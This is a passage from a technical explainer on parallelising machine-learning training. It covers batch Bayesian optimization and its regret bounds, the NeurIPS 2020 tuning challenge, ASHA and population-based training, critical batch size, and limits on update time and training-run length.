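The laboratory doesn't know y, so it fills in the model's prediction, μ(z). The predictions stay the same, but the uncertainty shrinks around z, which lowers the upper bounds of the neighbours. In the example, the second choice becomes 0.0075, and repeating the step gives 0.1 and then 0.0018. The model's standard deviations at the four settings, each just before its selection, are 0.58, 0.56, 0.71 and 0.41. For the four neighbours they would be 0.58, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.34, so the last three trials would add much less information.

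Suppose the second round gives scores of 0.5 at 0.001, 0.2 at 0.0075, −1.1 at 0.1 and 0.9 at 0.0018. The laboratory adopts 0.0018, which raises its best score from 0.6 to 0.9. With these results, a laboratory with one machine would have chosen the same four settings in the same order, so running them together saved three rounds without making the choices worse. Waiting for each result is most useful when a result is surprising. If 0.001 had scored 1.05, one standard deviation above the prediction, the laboratory with one machine would have tried 0.0013 next.

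*Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* (Contal, Buffoni and colleagues, 2013) uses the upper confidence bound to choose only the first trial in each round. The remaining trials go where the model is most uncertain, excluding settings that almost certainly can't be the best. In the example, the model can't yet rule out any untried setting, so this method would choose 0.001, both ends of the range, and either 0.0001 or 0.01. It would test 0.00001 even though the predicted score there is −0.71.

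*Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2017) uses randomness to spread out the trials. Thompson sampling draws a complete random function from the Gaussian process and tries the setting where that function is highest. Four draws usually peak at different settings, so the method can ignore pending trials.

The randomized kriging believer replaces each pending result with a random draw from the model's distribution for it (Sugiura, Takeuchi and Takeno, 2026, *Randomized Kriging Believer for Parallel Bayesian Optimization with Regret Bounds*). (Kriging is another name for prediction with a Gaussian process.) The laboratory then chooses its next setting as a sequential laboratory would if the draw were the real result. In the example, if the draw for 0.001 is 1.05, the next choice is 0.0013. If the draw equals the prediction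 or falls one standard deviation below it, the next choice is 0.0075.

### What the regret bounds say

For sequential search with the upper confidence bound, total regret after T trials is at most of order √(T·β·γ), where γ is the most information that T trials can provide about the function. With smooth kernels and few hyperparameters, γ grows so slowly that the average regret per trial falls almost as fast as 1/√T. If batching multiplies the average regret by c, the laboratory therefore needs about c² times as many trials to reach the same average regret, and K machines give a speedup of only K/c².

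Filling in pending results makes the model overconfident, because its uncertainty shrinks before any new information arrives. To prove a bound on regret, Desautels and colleagues widened the confidence intervals by a factor of e^C, where C is an upper limit on the information the pending results could contain. The simplest choice of C grows at least as fast as log K, so the regret bound grows at least in proportion to K, which cancels the guaranteed speedup.

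They avoided this by starting with a set of exploratory trials where the model is most uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't depend on the scores, so the laboratory can choose the whole set in advance and run it in parallel. After these trials, any later batch can add only a little information, and the regret bound is worse than the sequential one by a factor that does not depend on K. The speedup is proportional to K as long as the exploratory set is a small part of the search, which holds if K grows no faster than a power of log T.

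For the squared-exponential kernel, which assumes a very smooth function, the factor c is about 9 with one hyperparameter and 47,000 with two. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, c is e, or about 2.7, with any number of hyperparameters. Even then, c² is about 7.4, so the guaranteed speedup from 16 machines would be about two at best. These are worst-case limits, and the proof uses constants chosen for convenience, so they are a better guide to how regret grows than to what a laboratory should expect.

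Batches did much better than that in experiments, for which Desautels and colleagues left out the exploratory set and the widened intervals. An earlier version of their paper, Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, compared batches of ten with sequential search on functions drawn from a known Gaussian process. Sequential search was ahead during the first ten trials, but the two performed about equally well once the first batch of results arrived.

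Batch methods beat sequential search on one harder problem. The task was to find the pair of electrodes that best stimulated a leg muscle in rats with spinal injuries, using recorded data on 116 pairs. Within 200 trials, the sequential method settled on the best pair in only 18 of 100 runs, compared with about 40 for the batch methods. The data had many local peaks, and the sequential method often converged on one too early. The batch methods had to explore at first because they had no results to guide them. A sequential method with a better start might have done as well, so the result supports early exploration more than it supports batches.

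The method of Contal and colleagues explores in every round, so it needs no separate exploratory phase. They prove that the next upper-bound choice is, with high probability, no more uncertain than the last exploratory trial of the round before. The uncertainty of the upper-bound choices therefore shrinks about as fast as if all K trials in each round had served the search directly. After T rounds, the average regret of the best trial in each round is at most of order √(βγ/(TK)), the same rate as for TK trials in sequence. When there are many more rounds than trials per round, the speedup is close to K, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound does not count the poor scores of the exploratory trials, which is reasonable if the laboratory only wants a good final setting.

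Kandasamy and colleagues proved that, with Thompson sampling, n trials shared among K machines are almost as good as n trials in sequence, up to a constant factor. Their proof uses an exploratory phase like the one Desautels and colleagues used, but they suspect the phase is unnecessary. Chowdhury and Gopalan later reduced the bound for the upper-confidence method by a factor of order (ln T)^(3/2) when the function is fixed rather than drawn at random. Without an exploratory phase, however, their bound still grows at least in proportion to the batch size.

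Sugiura and colleagues removed this exploratory phase for one measure of success, the expected regret of the setting the laboratory finally adopts. Their bound on that regret is the same for any number of machines. A random draw from the model has the same distribution as the missing result it replaces, so on average the method chooses as well as a sequential one would if the draws were real results. The total regret over all trials still grows with K, and in 2026 nobody knew how to avoid an extra factor of about √K without an exploratory phase.

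In their experiments, which used 4, 8 or 16 machines and repeated each test 100 times, the new method did about as well as older rules of thumb that have no guarantees. Thompson sampling and the method of Desautels and colleagues, with confidence intervals set close to what the theory requires, often did worse, probably because they explored too much. A method with a strong guarantee for large batches can therefore make slower progress on ordinary problems.

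### Starting a new trial when a machine is free

All these bounds count trials, but a laboratory also has to consider how long the trials take. Kandasamy and colleagues calculated how much it loses by waiting for the slowest trial in each round, for several distributions of training time. With exponentially distributed times, K machines working in rounds complete about K/log K times as many trials as one machine. With 100 machines, the slowest trial in a round takes about 5.2 times as long as the average trial, so the laboratory completes about 19 times as many trials as it would with one machine, rather than 100 times as many.

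The alternative is to work asynchronously, giving each machine a new trial as soon as it finishes the last one. No machine is idle, but each trial is chosen without the results of the K − 1 trials still running. Asynchronous search is therefore slightly worse than search in rounds for the same number of trials, but Kandasamy and colleagues obtained a better bound for it over the same amount of time, because the extra trials outweigh the missing information.

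They tested this by tuning the number of units in each layer of a small image-recognition network. Each method had four graphics processors for two hours, and each trial took about 4 to 16 minutes. In nine repetitions, Thompson sampling completed 56 to 68 trials when run in rounds and 80 to 88 when run asynchronously. After longer training, the best networks it found classified about 77% of test images correctly with rounds and about 80% with asynchronous runs.

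Asynchronous random search completed the most trials, 93 to 105, and reached 76%, better than the 74% of the upper-confidence method of Desautels and colleagues, which worked in rounds. A more sophisticated rule for choosing settings can therefore lose its advantage if it leaves machines idle, although nine repetitions on one small network are weak evidence for the exact ranking.

### The 2020 black-box optimization challenge

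Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) organised a much larger comparison, a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2020, which they describe in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*. Each entry was a program that tuned standard models, such as decision trees, on real datasets. Each program had 16 rounds and could suggest eight settings per round, for a total of 128 trials. The organisers kept the number of rounds small because companies often care more about wall-clock time than about total computing.

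The final ranking used 60 tuning problems that the contestants had not seen. A score of 0 meant doing no better than a single random guess on average, and 100 meant finding the best known setting every time. Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search. The organisers also calculated how many random trials it would have taken to match each score.

| Program | Score | Random trials for the same score |
|---|---|---|
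| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, 1st place | 93.5 | 15,512 |
| NVIDIA, 2nd place | 92.9 | 12,089 |
| 20th place | 89.2 | 3,050 |
| TuRBO, the best of the supplied example programs | 88.9 | 2,756 |
| OpenTuner, the weakest of them | 76.9 | 156 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 |

The winning program needed less than a hundredth as many trials as random search to reach the same score. It ran them in 16 rounds on eight machines. But random trials don't depend on one another, so a laboratory with 15,512 machines could run them all in a single round. If all trials take equally long, random search would finish 16 times faster with 1,939 times as many machines. A laboratory with 128 machines and time for one round would reach a score of only about 76.

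The average scores exaggerate the difference in a typical run. When the organisers combined runs by median, random search scored 88.7 and the winner 99.2, so much of the winner's advantage came from avoiding occasional bad results. The contest had no sequential entries, so it cannot show how much the programs lost by choosing eight settings at a time. Programs also could not stop a weak run early, as many laboratories do.

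All of the top 20 programs predicted the scores of untried settings from earlier results, and all of the top ten combined several methods. NVIDIA's entry took half of each round's suggestions from TuRBO and half from another package, Scikit-Optimize. TuRBO scored 88.9 alone and Scikit-Optimize 88.1, but the combination scored 92.9. On some problems, one package made little progress and the other made up for it. Mixing methods is easy in rounds of eight, because both methods can contribute to every round and learn from all the results.

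A later survey, *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), lists the success of such combined methods among the contest's main lessons.

### The case for random search

Few researchers used these methods at the time. Turner and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of papers at NeurIPS 2019 involved hyperparameter tuning, but only 7% used anything other than manual tuning, random search or a regular grid.

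One advantage of random search over grid search is that it tests more values of each hyperparameter in the same number of trials. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio argued in 2012 that usually only a few hyperparameters matter much, and that which ones matter varies between datasets. A grid of 64 trials over three hyperparameters tests four values of each. If only the learning rate matters, 60 of those trials repeat a learning rate already tested, while 64 random trials test 64 different learning rates.

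Random search also has a guarantee that holds for any function and any number of hyperparameters. The chance that at least one of n random trials lands in the best 5% of settings is 1 − 0.95^n, which reaches 95% at 59 trials, and all 59 can run at once. Landing in the best 0.5% with the same confidence takes 598 trials, so random search finds a decent setting quickly but is poor at refining it.

Choosing random settings also takes almost no time, whereas selecting a large batch with a model can become a bottleneck. In *Large-Batch, Iteration-Efficient Neural Bayesian Design Optimization*, Ansari, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2023) tested standard selection rules for problems with several goals, such as designing a wing with high lift and low drag. One rule ran out of memory at 20 trials per round, and two others became much slower beyond 200. For larger batches, the team replaced the Gaussian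 process with a group of neural networks and treated uncertainty as one more goal to maximise.

Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, published by Varun Godbole and colleagues in 2023, recommends quasi-random search while researchers are still learning how the hyperparameters interact. This method spreads trials more evenly than random sampling would. Its results don't depend on how many trials run in parallel, and researchers can reanalyse them if they later decide to optimise something else. Once they have settled on a good range of settings, the guide suggests Bayesian optimization for the final search.

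## Population-based training and early stopping of weak runs

The tuning programs in the 2020 contest learned only from complete trials. If a model takes a week to train, 16 rounds of trials take 16 weeks, however many machines there are. But researchers can test a model at any time during training, and some settings do so badly that it shows almost at once. A laboratory that acts on these partial results can make a series of adaptive decisions in about the time of one training run.

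### Stopping weak runs early

In successive halving, a laboratory starts many runs with random hyperparameters, trains them all briefly and keeps the best 1/η of them. It continues those runs until each has had η times as much training, selects again, and repeats until the survivors have trained for the full length. The table shows a search over 64 settings with η = 4, in which each survivor resumes from where it stopped.

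| Stage | Runs still going | Training each has had by the end of the stage | Work added, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1/64 of a full run | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/16 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | a full run | 0.75 |

The total work is 3.25 full runs, compared with 64 if every run continued to the end. The critical path is one full run, because the laboratory makes its three selections while the eventual winner is training. With 64 machines the search takes exactly that long, but 63 of them are idle for the last three-quarters of the time. With four machines it would take only 1.375 times as long as a full run.

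The early stages resemble the bandit methods that quickly discard most of a long list, but those methods assume that each option's quality stays the same. A model's quality after a short run may differ from its quality at the end of training. If the setting that would produce the best final model has a 90% chance of surviving each of the three selections, it survives all three only 73% of the time. Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating successive halving with different lengths for the first stage, so that some runs get more training before the first selection.

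Successive halving also works in rounds, so machines can sit idle while they wait for slow runs (*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey). *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) removed this wait with an asynchronous version, ASHA. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA continues a run that ranks in the top quarter of those that have finished the same stage so far. If there is none, the machine starts a new random setting at the first stage.

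Some of these promotions are mistakes, because the best of the first four runs moves up at once, even if 30 better ones finish later. Li and colleagues estimate that the first stage produces roughly √n wrong promotions after n runs, or about 100 after 10,000 runs, so the share of wrong promotions shrinks as the search grows.

ASHA ran on 25 machines in tests on two tuning problems for image-recognition networks. On the harder problem, it reached a test error of 23% in under 25 minutes, compared with about 700 minutes on one machine. The speedup was therefore about proportional to the number of machines. On the easier problem, 25 machines were only ten times faster than one, because a single machine needed to try only a few hundred settings.

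In the ASHA paper's largest test, 500 machines tuned an LSTM, an older type of language model, using the same four stages as in the table. ASHA found good settings in about the average time needed to train one model. It reached a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting the next word) below 80 about three times faster than Vizier, Google's tuning service. ASHA's best model reached 76.6, compared with 78.4 for the published model the test was based on. Vizier ran without its early-stopping rule, which had a bug at the time, so part of ASHA's lead probably came from stopping weak runs at all.

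### Copying strong runs

ASHA draws new settings at random, and each run keeps the settings it started with. Population-based training, or PBT, uses the results to change the settings during training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, gave the algorithm, which in its commonest form runs as follows:

1. Start N models with random weights and random hyperparameters, and train them at the same time.
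2. After a set number of updates, measure each model's score.
3. If a model is in the bottom 20%, choose another at random from the top 20%, and replace the weak model's weights and hyperparameters with copies of the strong one's.
4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
5. Continue training and return to step 2. At the planned end, keep the best model.

The models do not have to reach step 2 at the same time, because each machine can read the others' latest scores and weights from shared storage. Other versions use softer selection. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses one in which any model can be copied, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

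A copied model keeps all the training that the stronger model has had. The final model therefore comes from one chain of updates of normal length, even if several machines computed different parts of it, so tuning takes about as long as training one model. In a translation experiment, each model trained for 400,000 updates, with a chance to change the hyperparameters every 2,000, or about 200 chances in all. A laboratory that waited for a complete run before each of 200 revisions would need about 200 times as long.

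PBT changes the settings during training, so it finds a schedule for each hyperparameter instead of a fixed value. This is useful because the best value often changes as training proceeds. The learning rate, for example, usually works best when it is high for much of the run and low at the end. With ten possible values at each of 200 points, there are 10^200 schedules, far too many to test in parallel. PBT instead settles each part of the schedule before moving on to the next.

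Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the value of copying with two searches that each try to maximise 1.2 − (a² + b²). Both start at a = b = 0.9, but one can improve only a and the other only b. Working separately, neither can get above 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker search copies the other's position every four steps and slightly changes its own direction, their progress on a and b combines, and they reach the maximum of 1.2.

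### The original experiments

The 2017 experiments covered games, translation and image generation.

| Task | Population | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 three-dimensional DeepMind Lab levels, % of human score | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| Four Atari games, % of human score | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games, % of human score | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation, BLEU score | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
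| Image generation, Inception score | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The game experiments compared PBT with random search using the same number of models. They used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error and is unstable. PBT helped partly by copying models that had been lucky in their exploration. On one maze level, 20 models with PBT scored 96, compared with 82 for random search. Copying only the hyperparameters gave 82 and copying only the weights gave 74, so the benefit came from copying both.

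The gain in translation was small, but the baseline was much stronger. Its learning-rate schedule came from extensive manual tuning and Bayesian optimization, which took many complete runs in sequence. During a single round of training, PBT found a similar schedule, in which the learning rate jumped by a factor of about a thousand near the start and then gradually decayed.

These results depended on large populations. On the Atari game Amidar, ten models averaged 1,511 points with PBT and 1,742 without it, while 80 models scored 3,018 with PBT and 2,055 without. Jaderberg and colleagues found that 20 to 40 models were enough for consistent gains. In the two experiments where they traced the models' ancestry, all the final models descended from a single initial one, so a small population can lose its variety before it finds a good region of the search space.

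### When early leaders are the wrong ones

PBT selects models by their current score, which can favour quick gains over larger ones that take longer. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) demonstrated this in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* with the learning rate of an image-recognition network. Lowering the learning rate improves accuracy almost immediately, so PBT kept selecting models with lower rates and reduced the rate far too early. The resulting schedules reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand. Training more than the 50 models PBT used at a time would not have solved the problem, because the advantage of a high learning rate appears only later in training.

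*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in simulated robots, using 32 models and selecting among them every million steps. On a walking task, PBT scored 3,822 and random search 3,309 after 50 million steps. After a billion steps, PBT had reached only 3,870 and random search 7,005, and PBT was behind on four of the five tasks. A simulated humanoid that has learned to run on one leg, for example, has to get worse before it can improve, and frequent selection eliminates models while their scores are lower. PBT sometimes fell behind independent runs even when all the models had the same fixed hyperparameters, so loss of variety was a problem in itself.

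A better rule for choosing new settings can make PBT work with small populations. *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts, 2020) replaces the random changes in step 4 with a Gaussian process that predicts how much each setting will raise the score before the next selection. With four models, PBT did worse than random search on three of four control tasks. The new method, PB2, beat PBT by 24% to 57% on those three and was 8% behind it on the fourth.

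Parker-Holder and colleagues also proved a bound on regret, treating the final score as the sum of the gains in each interval. But the setting that gives the largest gain in one interval can reduce later gains. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, showed that such methods are guaranteed to approach only the results of the greedy schedule, which takes the largest immediate gain in each interval, not those of the best overall schedule. In the experiments by Doulazmi and colleagues, PB2 also fell behind random search in the long run.

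### Selecting on several timescales

Waiting longer between selections gives runs that start slowly more time to improve, but it leaves fewer chances to adapt. An interval of 1% of training allows about 100 selections, and an interval of a third allows two before the end. The best interval varies between tasks, so several newer methods use more than one.

Dalibard and Jaderberg divided their 50 workers into 18 evaluators and four groups of eight models. One group selected models by their current accuracy. The other three selected them by how quickly a copy of each model improved when an evaluator trained it with the next group's settings. This favors models that can do well after the learning rate falls. The method reached 76.5% accuracy, almost the same as the manual schedule, but each experiment used about 50 times as much computing as one training run.

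Doulazmi and colleagues used a simpler approach, with four groups that select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively. If a model from a slower group beats one in a faster group, the faster group can copy that model's weights and hyperparameters. When a slower group copies from a faster one, it takes only the weights, so it does not inherit a learning rate that has fallen too early. On the walking task, this method scored 9,545 after a billion steps, well ahead of random search and ordinary PBT.

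With only eight models, too few to divide into groups, *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) uses one interval at a time. The interval starts at 1% of the training budget. Whenever progress stalls, the method doubles the interval and restarts with partly reset weights. Across eight image-recognition and control tasks, it did better than random search, ASHA and most earlier versions of PBT, even when those versions could use the best of four intervals for each task. One earlier version, BG-PBT, did slightly better when tuned this way, but the difference was not statistically significant and the tuning took four times as much computing.

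The same comparison included SMAC3, which combines early stopping with predictions of how untried settings will perform. It did no better than random search overall, probably because it spent much of its budget on short runs, which worked well for a simulated hopping robot but badly for the humanoid.

### Use with large language models

PBT helped train game-playing systems for Quake III and StarCraft II. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues wrote in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (November 2026) that developers had made little use of it in the later training of language models. They tried it on reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. Eight copies of a four-billion-parameter model trained for 66 hours each, using 2,112 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). They replaced a model only if it was in the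 bottom quarter and far behind the best. If the gap was smaller, they changed its hyperparameters but kept its weights, which helps preserve variety.

The table gives accuracy on a set of logic puzzles near the end of training. The last column is for the model that did best on separate validation puzzles.

| Starting settings | Method | Average of eight models, % | Best model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
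| Tuned by hand | Independent runs | 75.4 | 78.0 |
| Tuned by hand | Population | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| Poor | Independent runs | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| Poor | Population | 76.4 | 76.7 |

A laboratory that already has good settings and needs only one model would gain almost nothing from population-based training on this task, but one with poor settings would gain a lot. The researchers had found the good settings through successive trial runs, and the population recovered most of their benefit in the time of one run, helped by the fact that people had chosen the range of values it could explore. Much of the recovery came from copying weights, since the average was still 70.1% with copying but no changes to the hyperparameters.

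The schedule of settings also mattered. On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues combined the population's final settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it. These models did better than those with the original settings but worse than the population.

The models in these experiments had at most nine billion parameters, and training changed only a small set of added weights. A population of eight needs about eight times the compute of one run, so a lab that already uses most of its machines for a single large run cannot tune that run this way.

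## The chain of steps inside a single training run

Early stopping and population-based training fit many decisions into the time of one training run, but they don't make the run itself any shorter, because its updates still have to follow one another. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, each update has the form

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η·g(θₜ₋₁).

θ stands for the model's parameters and η for the learning rate. The gradient, g, is the slope of the model's error with respect to each parameter, and the computer has to calculate it at the parameters that the previous update produced.

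The length of a run is the number of updates multiplied by the time each one takes. A laboratory can reduce the number of updates by using a larger batch, the set of training examples from which it estimates the gradient. Machines can process different examples at the same time, so with enough of them a large batch takes hardly longer than a small one. Larger batches eventually stop helping in ordinary training, as well as on the worst-case functions that the lower bounds for convex optimization concern.

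### Why larger training batches stop helping

A batch gives only an estimate of the gradient, because its examples are a random sample. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much the noise in this estimate slows training. A version with a single parameter shows the argument. Suppose that the true slope is G, that the slopes for single examples vary around it with variance σ², and that the error curve has curvature H. The estimate from a batch of B examples then has mean G and variance σ²/B. One update lowers the error by an average of

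ηG² − ½η²H(G² + σ²/B).

The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. With the best learning rate, the error falls by

(G²/2H) / (1 + b/B), where b = σ²/G².

A perfect estimate of the slope would lower the error by G²/2H. The quantity b is the gradient noise scale. Doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per update when the batch is much smaller than b, but adds almost nothing when it is much larger. With many parameters, if the curvature is the same in every direction, G² becomes the sum of the squared slopes and σ² the sum of their variances.

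If b stays constant during training, a run that would take Smin updates with perfect gradients takes S = Smin(1 + b/B) updates. It processes E = B·S = Smin(B + b) examples. This number is smallest for very small batches, where it approaches Emin = Smin·b. So S/Smin − 1 equals b/B, E/Emin − 1 equals B/b, and multiplying the two gives

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1.

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical training batch size as Emin/Smin, the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of updates. They find it by fitting the curve (S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1 to complete training runs, where S is the number of updates and E is the number of examples. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of both.

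In an invented example, a language model needs at least 10,000 updates and at least 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to reach a certain error. The critical batch size is 10 billion divided by 10,000, or one million tokens.

| Tokens per update | Updates | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 250,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
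| 4 million | 12,500 | 50 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

If each machine handles 100,000 tokens per update, ten machines finish 5.5 times as fast as one. A hundred machines finish only 1.8 times as fast as ten and use 5.5 times as much computing. The equation is a form of Amdahl's law, because it can be rearranged as S = Smin + Emin/B, where Smin is the serial part and Emin is the work that the machines can share.

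The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, a simple error curve and an ideal learning rate, but the trade-off curve fitted most of the team's experiments well. The critical size ranged from about 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to probably more than 10 million observations for the team version of the video game Dota 2. It typically grew at least tenfold during a run. As a model improves, its gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so later updates need more examples.

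In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of batch size without assuming a formula for it. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of model, dataset and training algorithm, and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. In every combination, increasing the batch size at first reduced the number of updates needed in proportion, then by less and less, and finally not at all. The largest useful batch varied widely, and was much larger for training algorithms with momentum, which carry over part of each update to the next. A better algorithm can therefore shorten the chain. Some earlier researchers had reported that large batches produce worse models. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that they necessarily do, and traced much of the disagreement to differences in tuning and computing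 budgets.

### Data, not model size, raises the limit

Developers usually enlarge a language model and its training data together, so it is hard to tell which one changes the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, using models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They define the critical batch size as the point where training needs 20% more updates than it would if each doubling of the batch size had halved the number of updates. On the curve above, this is roughly a fifth of the critical size defined by McCandlish and colleagues.

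According to the formulas that Zhang and colleagues fitted, making a model ten times larger raises the critical batch size by only 22% if the amount of data stays the same, while training the same model on ten times as much data roughly triples it. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) also found that the critical batch size depends on data and not on model size, using the original definition and a different training setup. For each batch size, they trained models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results, and used it to estimate how much data that batch size needed to reach the same error.

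In both studies, the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. A run with 100 times as much data can therefore use batches about ten times as large, but it still needs about ten times as many updates. Bergsma and colleagues conclude that a laboratory that wants to finish training quickly may do best with a small model trained on a lot of data, because each update is quick and the batches can be large.

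In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the limit changes during a run. They took copies of two OLMo language models, with one and seven billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They trained each copy for two billion more tokens at several batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the error. For both models, this size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. If it stops growing there, the number of updates beyond that point rises in direct proportion to the data. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their measurements fit the square-root law.

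They also found that the gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. Language models usually train with Adam, an algorithm the 2018 derivation doesn't cover. Bergsma and colleagues showed that the trade-off curve still describes language-model training well, but measuring gradient noise is not a reliable way to find the critical batch size.

Because the limit is low at first, Merrill and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with a batch size that doubled twice during the run. They compared this run with two others that used fixed batch sizes. Each run used about 660 billion tokens.

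| Tokens per update | Updates saved | Final training loss | Error on answers to test questions, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million throughout | 0% | 2.5486 | 1.000 |
| 4.2, then 8.4, then 16.8 million | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.008 |
| 16.8 million throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.019 |

The growing batch gave the lowest training loss, but the small batch did best on the test questions. These differences are small and may be due to chance, because each kind of batch was run only once. The large batch reduced quality very little, so a laboratory that cared mainly about time might choose it and finish in a quarter of the updates.

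In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost equally well with any batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, which reduced the number of updates from about 40,000 with the smallest batch to 5,000 with the largest. The older trade-off curve implies that the smallest batch always uses data best, but in practice very small batches do slightly worse. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a three-term formula that allows for both a best batch size and a critical batch size.

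### The least time one update can take

Once larger batches stop helping, a laboratory can shorten the run only by making each update faster. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which takes the output of the one below as its input. To compute a gradient, the machines work forward through all the blocks and then backward. They can split up the examples, the blocks or the large matrix multiplications inside a block, but they still have to process the blocks in order.

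Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated the shortest possible time for an update. In their simplified model, each block requires two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a model with 100 blocks requires 400 in sequence. On an Nvidia A100 chip, even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds. Sending results between chips also takes microseconds, so they allow 9 microseconds for each step. An update therefore takes at least 400 × 9 = 3,600 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips the laboratory has.

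Updates in ordinary training take far longer than this minimum. A run on 20 trillion tokens with 16.8 million tokens per update needs about 1.2 million updates. If it lasts 90 days, each update takes 6.5 seconds, 1,800 times the minimum.

When a laboratory divides an update among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic, but the chips exchange more data in total and spend more of their time waiting for it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that for three-month runs on Nvidia's H100 chips, this waiting begins to reduce efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual steps of arithmetic), roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time. At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a three-month run becomes impossible, because the updates would not fit in three months even at 3.6 milliseconds each.

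These estimates assume batches of about 4 million tokens. Both limits rise with the square of the batch size and fall with the square of the number of blocks, so they could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A batch of 16.8 million tokens would raise them about 18 times. In their main scenario, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph let the critical batch size grow with the sixth root of total computing. If it grew with the cube root, as DeepSeek's results suggested, runs could stay efficient up to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The square-root law for data points to a rate in between. If a laboratory enlarges the model and the data equally, the data grows with the square root of computing, so the critical batch size grows with the fourth root.

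The limits also grow with the square of the time allowed, so a run that has to finish in one month instead of three can be only a ninth as large.

### How long frontier runs last

The largest training runs have become longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates from 38 leading language models that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. For notable models of all kinds, it estimates a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Without them, laboratories would have needed more chips to train models of the same size.

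There is an economic reason for this trend to end: a run usually keeps the algorithms and hardware it started with, so a laboratory that starts later can use better ones. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date and training starts T years earlier. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective computing in the run is proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

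Given the uncertainty about rates of progress, the limit could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a critique of Epoch AI's original model, found that past runs had stayed within all but the shortest of the model's limits, but that the data did not support its account of how researchers choose the length of a run. The calculation is therefore better evidence for a maximum length than for how long the next run will last.

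### Reinforcement learning on long answers

After training a language model on existing text, developers often continue with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many problems, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers adds a second chain of steps inside each update, because the model has to produce each token before it can start on the next. When it trains on existing text, it can learn to predict every token of a document at once, because the preceding tokens are already there.

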